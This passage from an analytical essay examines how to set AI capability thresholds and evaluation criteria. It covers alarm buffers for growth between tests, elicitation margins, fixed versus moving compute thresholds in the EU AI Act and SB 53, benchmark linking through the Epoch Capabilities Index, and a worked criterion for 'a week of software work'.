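An alarm has to go off before a model reaches the threshold, because abilities keep growing between tests. Suppose a company tests its best model every *D* months and the measured ability doubles every *T* months. A model just below the alarm today will have improved by a factor of 2^(*D*/*T*) by the next test. To keep it from passing the threshold *c* unnoticed, the company should set the alarm at

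alarm = *c* / 2^(*D*/*T*)

If ability doubles every four months and tests are run every six months, the alarm should be set at the threshold divided by about 2.8. For a time-horizon threshold of 40 hours, that is about 14 hours. The table lists the factor for other cases.

| Time between tests | Doubling every 8 months | Every 4.7 months | Every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
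| 6 months | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 12 months | 2.8 | 5.9 | 8 |

The first two doubling times are real estimates from AISI. In November 2025 it estimated that the time horizon for cybersecurity tasks was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A company that tested every six months and trusted the first estimate would have set its alarm at the threshold divided by 1.7. A model just under that alarm would have reached 1.4 times the threshold by the next test at the faster rate. AISI also warns that time horizons are "inexact predictors of performance", which is a reason to lower the alarm further.

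*D* should also include the time it takes to build safeguards. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first failing to rule out the Critical level. Adding a month to the six-month interval raises the factor from 2.8 to 3.4.

In October 2024, by contrast, Anthropic lengthened the interval for one of its testing triggers from three months to six, because the shorter interval had forced its teams to test often rather than well. Under the formula, a longer interval requires a larger buffer. But in the same revision, Anthropic replaced its fixed sixfold buffer with informal estimates of future progress. It explained that the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to justify a precise number. Both reasons are fair, but uncertainty about the right buffer is little reason to choose a smaller one.

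The formula assumes smooth growth in something that can double, so it doesn't work for percentages or sudden leaps. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on Zero Energy was zero and GPT-6 Astra's was 100%, so success rates could not have given any warning between the two. Measuring partial progress can give earlier warning. On AISI's easier network, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the attack's 32 steps but never finished it. The later Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and sometimes finished. Testing every new model before anyone uses it, even inside the company, also helps more with leaps than testing on a fixed schedule.

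Elicitation calls for another margin. The word refers to the work of getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools, repeated attempts and computing budget. OpenAI describes its test results as a "lower bound", since better tools or further training could bring out more. Attackers may have months to find such improvements, while evaluators often have days. If the best achievable performance is *e* times what the company measured, the alarm should be at

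alarm = *c* / (*e* × 2^(*D*/*T*))

With *e* at 2, four-month doublings and six-month intervals, the alarm is set at the threshold divided by 5.7, or about 7 hours for a 40-hour threshold. An *e* of 2 isn't extreme, given that changing two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. The drawback is more early alarms. If the company had already measured the model's best performance, this alarm would sound ten months before the model reached the threshold.

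Anthropic's original policy also set the effort to spend on elicitation at 1% of computing power. Since 2024 the company has instead had to match the effort it expects from potential attackers. The newer requirement reflects the actual risk more closely but is harder for outsiders to check.

### Fixed thresholds or case-by-case judgement

By setting a fixed threshold, a company commits itself before it knows which model will be affected and how much money is at stake. When OpenAI got the Astra results, it had already published a definition of Critical and a rule requiring stronger safeguards during development for any model that met it. Without these, agreeing on a pause while preparing a launch would have been much harder.

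Thresholds written early can be wrong. Anthropic's first policy required ASL-3 safeguards for a model able to survive and copy itself without human help. In 2024 the company decided that this ability, at the level it had first described, wasn't dangerous enough to need those safeguards, and turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that triggers more testing. The text of the change is compatible both with a supporter's view that Anthropic learned something about the threat and with a critic's view that it moved the line as its models got closer.

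Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security must withstand on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to need that security. It argued that people were much more likely to misuse such a model by getting around its refusals than by stealing it. That may well be correct, but the argument would have been more convincing a year earlier.

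GovAI's view of version 3.0 is that honesty about constraints is better than retaining commitments that a company won't follow. This is right, since such commitments protect nobody, but a company now has to persuade mainly itself that a risk assessment is good enough. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision. Outside review is compulsory only if a model has crossed the automated research threshold and the public report leaves out important information, or if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for it.

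Case-by-case judgement can draw on better evidence than any test chosen years ago can provide, as AISI's December results show. But it is a much weaker check when the company that wants to release the model also judges the argument for releasing it. Anthropic acknowledges this problem and says in its policy that outside bodies with power over all leading developers are probably the best way to decide which safety arguments are adequate.

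## How to write criteria that hold up

An outside body judging AI models would have to choose thresholds, dates and tests just as companies do, so its verdicts could flip for the same reasons. Several remedies make a verdict less sensitive to these choices, or at least show readers how sensitive it is, but each can fail.

### Report the tipping point

The easiest remedy is to publish the value at which the verdict would change. For example, one claim is that AI will manage a month of work, or 167 hours, by the end of 2027. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 320 minutes in late November 2025, so the horizon would have to double almost five times in 767 days. The claim comes true if the doubling time is shorter than about 154 days. Readers can compare this with METR's three trends, which have doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days, and see that only the 196-day trend makes the claim false.

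Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted a bent line to the abilities of frontier models and counted a change as an acceleration if the slope at least doubled. In April 2024 the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, which they give as a factor of 1.95. That didn't count as an acceleration under their rule, but it would have with a threshold of 1.9. Because they published the factor, readers can judge the change without relying much on the verdict.

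For the same reason, evaluators should publish the slope of a model's success curve along with its 50% horizon.

A tipping point covers one choice at a time. For several choices at once, the psychologist Sara Steegen and colleagues proposed multiverse analysis in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (2016). Before analysing data, researchers have to decide whom to exclude, how to group people and how to code their answers. A multiverse analysis builds a data set for every reasonable combination of these decisions, runs the same test on each and shows all the results. Four decisions with three options each give 81 data sets. Steegen and colleagues applied this method to a study that linked women's menstrual cycles to their religious and political attitudes. The effects were statistically significant in some data sets and far from significant in many others.

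Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson developed a similar method in *Specification Curve Analysis* (2020). They list every analysis that is justified, valid and not a duplicate of another, then plot the estimates from smallest to largest above a chart of the choices behind each one. This shows which choices drive the result. To test the curve as a whole, they shuffle the data to remove any real effect and rerun every analysis, repeating this many times to see how often chance produces results as strong as the real ones. They applied the method to the claim that hurricanes with female names kill more people. Most of the 1,728 analyses found more deaths from those hurricanes, but very few of the results were statistically significant.

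The six analyses of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon described earlier form a small multiverse analysis. At a 50% success rate, three of them put the time horizon above a working day and three put it below.

"Three out of six" is not a 50% chance, because the fraction depends on which analyses are counted. Two of the three negative results come from leaving out METR's public tasks. Someone who added three more variants of that analysis would get three out of nine without learning anything. All six also rely on METR's tasks, so they would share any error those tasks introduce.

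### Make the choices before seeing the results

Evaluators can remove some of these choices by settling the measure, the measurement window and the exclusions in advance. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, did this with a pre-registered protocol and a copy of Epoch AI's capability scores frozen in April 2026. The audit then repeated the analysis with Artificial Analysis's index, and two of its results kept the same direction. That index covered only 10,192 of the 18,574 papers, so the check provides less evidence about the rest. To convert a threshold between the two indexes, which use different units, the audit used the score at the same percentile of the papers.

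Ho and colleagues give an idea of what happens when the analysis makes a choice after seeing the data. Their method picks the date of the bend itself. In simulated data with no acceleration at all, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that progress has really sped up, and the method always notices when it has. After an alarm, the probability is

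0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.38) ≈ 40%

An alarm doubles the probability but is still more likely to be false than true. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate. Naming the suspected date in advance would give the method fewer chances to fit noise.

A criterion also needs a rule for what happens when the test changes or ends, because this often happens before the forecasts about it resolve. The Loebner contest ended and left a Metaculus question without an answer. OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, and later withdrew that recommendation. A workable rule might keep the original version as long as anyone can run it, name a successor for when the best models all score near the top, and let a named judge decide if the test disappears.

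Criteria set early can be bad, and the people who wrote them are then stuck with them. They can limit the damage by allowing corrections that apply only to future results, and by publishing the verdict under both the original and corrected criteria for a while.

### Carry the threshold over to the next test

A successor test isn't much help unless evaluators know which score on it corresponds to the old threshold. Exam boards solve this by repeating some of last year's questions in this year's exam. If this year's students do as well as last year's on the shared questions but worse on the rest, the new exam is probably harder. Giving both tests to the same test takers also works, and this is often easier to arrange for AI, since evaluators can run the same model on both.

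The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) links benchmarks through shared models. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α sets how quickly scores rise as *C* passes *D*. A model with *C* equal to *D* should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates these values together from a large table of scores, then sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included.

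The table can have many gaps. Ho and colleagues, who introduced the method, had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if a third model shares a benchmark with each.

Solving the formula for capability, with *s* as the score, gives

*C* = *D* + ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) / α

The programming test WeirdML and the puzzle test ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, with slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model that scores 60% on WeirdML therefore has a capability of 145.4 + 0.405 / 0.08, or about 150.5, and should score about 74% on ARC-AGI. If WeirdML became unavailable, 74% on ARC-AGI would be the natural replacement for a 60% threshold on WeirdML.

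Converting a benchmark score into a capability estimate gets much less accurate as the score approaches 100%. A three-point error in a WeirdML score moves the estimate by 1.5 points if the score is 50%, but by about eight if it is 95%. *A benchmark is a sensor* finds the same effect in a toy model of the index, where one estimate has a margin of error of 0.75 points and another, based on a score of 95%, has a margin of four. Evaluators should therefore link two tests before scores on the older one approach 100%.

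The index assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. Ho and colleagues found that this works fairly well for benchmarks with plenty of data, but not for every company's models. Claude models did better than predicted on the coding test SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while several Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Linking a coding test to the index mostly through Claude models would make the test look easier than it is for other companies' models. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* adds that some tasks are trivial for people and hard for AI, so a single scale of difficulty can't fit both. The index is therefore a poor basis for claims about human-level ability.

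The index also assumes that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve. A different curve would leave the order of the models almost unchanged, but it could stretch or shrink the distances between them. So the index supports a claim that one model is better than another more strongly than a claim that progress has doubled in speed. The choice of benchmarks also affects the index. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two would roughly double its weight without adding any questions.

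The level of capability that a given ECI score represents can change. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, scores may shift when new data come in, and the group may revisit its two anchor models. A criterion that requires "170 on the ECI" should therefore name a dated copy of the index. It could also require a model as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is equivalent to 170 today and would still apply if the index changed units.

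Neither wording helps with close cases. Epoch AI puts GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7 (interval 159.0–164.9) and Claude Fable 5 at 162.5 (159.3–165.8). A threshold of 162 would separate the two models, even though their intervals overlap too much to rank them.

### Fixed and moving lines

A threshold can stay fixed or rise as AI improves. Laws based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, show the consequences of each choice. Lawmakers like this measure because developers can calculate it without testing the model and because it correlates with ability.

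The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, according to the text on ai-act-law.eu. Its developer then has extra duties. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A company that uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations for the original run and 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning therefore exceeds the Californian threshold, although neither stage would alone.

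Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed such thresholds. They projected the world's AI computing power, assigned 30–40% of it to training released models, and divided that share among large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017–2023. They compared the fixed thresholds with a moving one, set at a tenth of the computing power used in the largest training run so far. They report cumulative totals for the fixed thresholds but yearly counts for the moving one, so the table converts the totals to yearly figures by subtracting each year's median from the next year's.

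| Median forecast | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10²⁵, total by the end of the year | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 |
| Over 10²⁵, new that year | 22 | 32 | 40 | 48 |
| Over 10²⁶, total by the end of the year | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 |
| Over 10²⁶, new that year | 7 | 17 | 23 | 34 |
| Over a tenth of the largest, new that year | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

The number of new models above the fixed thresholds grows every year, while the number above the moving threshold stays at about 15. These forecasts are rough, with a 90% interval for 2028 of 103–306 models for the total above 10²⁵ FLOP and 7–35 for the moving threshold.

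Actual counts become available only after a long delay. A list from Epoch AI that runs to mid-2025 has 33 models over 10²⁵ and another 22 that might be. The best available figures for December 2026 are still forecasts from spring 2025. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 24 models over 10²⁶, and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives about 30, with scenarios from 10 to 80.

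Counting the models above a compute threshold is hard because many companies don't disclose their training compute. Epoch AI's estimates from benchmark scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The developer of Inflection-2.5 reported using 40% of GPT-4's compute, or 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is just under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI counted the model anyway because it reasoned that Inflection-2.5 must have taken at least as much compute as its weaker predecessor, which had needed 10²⁵ FLOP.

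The number of models matters because regulators have limited staff. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when the EU gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. If the forecast of 77 models is right, each person would have about two models to oversee. With a moving threshold, there would be more than two people for each of the year's 15 new models. Kumar and Manning warn that their counts don't translate directly into legal cases, since some models never reach the European market and companies that modify a model may also have duties. Even so, the drafters of the safety chapter in the EU's code of practice had planned for far fewer, assuming that only 5 to 15 companies would be affected, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

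The Act requires the European Commission to update the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to spare their own companies. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) proposed regular reviews in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). A duty to update "when necessary" evidently isn't enough to get a threshold changed. Fixed review dates or a formula for updating the threshold would be harder to put off.

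Moving thresholds have a worse problem when the concern is danger, because they can exempt new models that are at least as able to do harm as the models they once covered. The compute used to train frontier models has been growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, today's record amount would fall below a tenth of the new record in 17 to 20 months, and a threshold set at a tenth of the record would no longer cover a new model trained with that amount. The findings in SB 53, reprinted in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), state that models behind the frontier may one day pose a catastrophic risk.

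One company can also move a threshold for everybody if it is set relative to the largest training run. Before February 2025, the largest run with an estimate on Epoch AI's list was Gemini 1.0 Ultra's, at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Then xAI released Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A threshold at a tenth of the record would have risen ninefold, and a new model trained with as much compute as GPT-4o (3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP) would have gone from well above it to slightly below.

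Kumar and Manning note that the choice between a fixed and a moving threshold depends partly on whether the risk comes from a model's absolute scale or from its position relative to the frontier. A fixed threshold suits the first kind of risk, while a moving one suits the second and is also useful when inspectors are scarce. A law can use both, requiring light duties such as incident reports above the fixed threshold and full evaluations above the moving one.

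### Let the costs of error set the line

Some verdicts trigger an action, such as stronger safeguards. In those cases the threshold can come from the costs of being wrong. Let *p* be the probability that a model has crossed a dangerous line. Let *C* be the cost of acting needlessly and *L* the loss from failing to act when the model has crossed. The expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*) × *C* and that of waiting is *p* × *L*, so acting is cheaper when

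*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

Suppose needless safeguards would cost $20 million in delays, and missing a real crossing would do $380 million of harm. The company should act once the probability of a crossing exceeds 20 / (20 + 380), or 5%, rather than wait until a crossing is more likely than not.

Suppose the danger begins at a true time horizon of 40 hours, and the uncertainty about the true horizon follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of one doubling. The table shows the measured horizon at which the company should act, not including any buffer for progress between tests.

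| Loss compared with cost | Act when the probability exceeds | Measured horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 40 hours |
| 4 times | 20% | 22 hours |
| 19 times | 5% | 13 hours |
| 99 times | 1% | 8 hours |

Nobody knows *L* precisely, but the rule still works even if the estimate is far off. If the estimated harm in the example rises from $38 million to $3.8 billion, the measured horizon falls from about 30 hours to about 7. A hundredfold difference in estimated harm thus shifts the horizon by a little over two doublings, or eight months at METR's latest doubling time.

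The rule works badly when the person applying it doesn't bear the full loss. If the company would pay only $20 million of the $380 million, its own threshold would be 50%, and it would wait until the measured horizon reached 40 hours, about six months later than it should. A regulator or insurer could correct this by making the company responsible for the full loss. The rule is also of little use for extreme losses. With $20 billion at stake, the company should act at a probability of 0.1%, and no existing evaluation can show that the probability is lower than that.

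### Ask for the result twice

The first system to pass a test has often been lucky, and a second test catches many of these cases. In the earlier example, a system with a true success rate of 82% had a 26% chance of scoring at least 85% on 100 questions, but it has only a 7% chance of doing so on two independent sets. Among ten such systems, requiring a second test lowers the chance that at least one gets an undeserved pass from 95% to about 50%, and requiring a third lowers it to 16%.

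Requiring a system to pass two tests means that some systems that deserve to pass will fail. One with a true rate of 88%, for example, would fail at least one of the two about a quarter of the time. The second test also has to be independent of the first. Running the same questions again only averages out the variation between attempts, so it can't correct for a set of questions that happens to suit the system. A test run by a different team, with new questions and its own software, is a much better check.

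It makes sense to withhold a verdict on a claimed achievement until someone has confirmed it. For dangerous abilities, safeguards should be put in place after the first alarm, and no one should remove them without confirmation that this is safe. OpenAI followed roughly this order with GPT-6 Astra, which it treated as Critical three months before the UK AI Security Institute's results supported the rating.

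Even careful rules leave gaps, so a criterion should say who fills them. A resolution council is a small group, named in advance, that gives its best judgement when the written rules don't settle a question. Gwern had this role in Scott Alexander's bet on image generators. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right about 90% of the time. But three judges with the same employer or the same view of AI may make the same mistakes, and adding more judges like them wouldn't help. It is better for each side to choose one judge and for those two to choose the third. Metaculus's original rules for weakly general AI, by contrast, let the question's author choose both experts.

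A council could also count a criterion as met when nobody has tried to meet it, provided the council is at least 95% sure that a competent laboratory could do so with existing methods. That requires far more judgement than reading a score, and a cautious council might never be that sure.

### Loopholes

Successor tests, conversions and councils give people more ways to move the goalposts when people invent them after seeing the results. A rule written in 2026 for what happens when a test saturates in 2027 leaves less room for this than having no rule, because without one somebody will have to improvise. The dangerous provision is an open-ended right to revise the threshold. A waiting period before any revision takes effect would make it harder to change the threshold for a model that is about to cross it.

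Using several criteria creates a different problem, because each one adds a chance of declaring success wrongly. If a system has an independent 10% chance of passing each of five tests undeservedly, it has a 41% chance of passing at least one. Requiring all five nearly eliminates undeserved passes, but one odd test can then delay the verdict for years. Requiring two passes out of three is a reasonable compromise. With a 10% chance of an undeserved pass on each test, the chance of passing at least two is under 3%, while a system that deserves to pass and has a 90% chance on each will succeed 97% of the time. Whoever writes the criterion has to set the required number of passes before the first test.

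Detailed rules can also measure the wrong thing. Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* gives several examples. Someone who wants to know about the risk of war might ask whether an incident in the South China Sea will kill anyone, but a battleship accidentally running over a fishing boat would count. The answer to a question about superhuman play at Angry Birds depends mostly on whether anybody bothers to work on the problem. Asking when AI can do 100% of jobs may give a very different date from asking about 99.999%, because a few odd occupations could be surprisingly hard to automate.

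Adding detail often makes this worse, since each extra clause can fail for an irrelevant reason. A sentence stating the purpose helps more, because it lets a council reject the fishing boat without rewriting the rules. The council could abuse this power, so it should have to publish its reasons and the verdict under a literal reading.

### A week of software work

"AI can do a week of software work" has no threshold, no date and no judge. A full version could look like this:

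| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Find out when a company can give an AI agent a week of ordinary software work and usually get a usable result |
| Tasks | 60 unpublished tasks from at least ten companies, newer than the training data of every model tested, each with a median time of 30–50 hours for three paid professionals |
| Conditions | A written brief, normal tools, no human help after the start, and a budget no larger than a professional's pay for the same task |
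| Success | Two outside engineers, who don't know whether a person or an AI did the work, would accept it with less than an hour of corrections |
| Threshold | Success on at least 48 tasks (80%), with the results for every task made public |
| Confirmation | A second team gets the same verdict with 60 fresh tasks within three months |
| Deadline | A model released by 31 December 2027; the organisers also publish the release date of the first model to pass |
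| Changes | If the organisers replace the tasks, five models that score between 20% and 90% on the old set take both sets, and the council converts the threshold |
| Council | One judge from each side and a third chosen by those two, who rule by majority and only on points that the rules leave open |

A model with a true success rate of 75% would pass the first round about 23% of the time and both rounds about 5% of the time. One with a true rate of 85% would pass both about 80% of the time. The criterion requires timing three people on each of 120 tasks of about 40 hours, which takes about 14,400 hours, or about seven years of full-time work. Timing one person per task would take a third of the time but make the task lengths less certain.

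The five shared models need to be close to the threshold. When METR changed its tasks, the horizons of old models fell while those of recent ones rose, so a conversion based on old models would have adjusted the recent models' horizons down instead of up.

Anyone writing a criterion can check how the verdict would change with a different deadline, success rate or set of tasks. For example, METR's result for GPT-6 Astra puts the 50% success horizon at about 40 hours in September 2026. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon was between 5.5 and 11 times shorter than the 50% horizon. If that ratio holds and the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, AI would reach 80% success on a week of work, on tasks like METR's, between about June and mid-September 2027.

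| Tasks and success rate | By the end of 2026 | By June 2027 | By the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, 50% | yes | yes | yes |
| METR's tasks, 80% | no | too close to call | yes |
| Tasks on which horizons are half as long, 80% | no | no | probably yes |
| Tasks on which horizons are 33 times shorter, 80% | no | no | no |

The last row uses the gap that Naam calculated between OpenAI's horizon on its own work and the one extrapolated from METR's chart. This gap delays the crossing by 18 months, to the winter of 2028–29. Raising the success rate from 50% to 80% delays it by 9 to 12 months, and halving the horizons delays it by less than four. The choice of tasks can therefore matter more than the other two choices, and it is the one most likely to be left out of a headline.

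The rewritten criterion uses real companies' tasks and human reviewers, so its result would probably fall between the second and fourth rows. Informed people could therefore reasonably disagree about whether it will be met by the end of 2027, which is what a bet or forecast needs. Someone who only wants a true statement about today can stay closer to the measurement and say that in September 2026, the best public model succeeded about half the time on METR's software tasks that take a professional a week.
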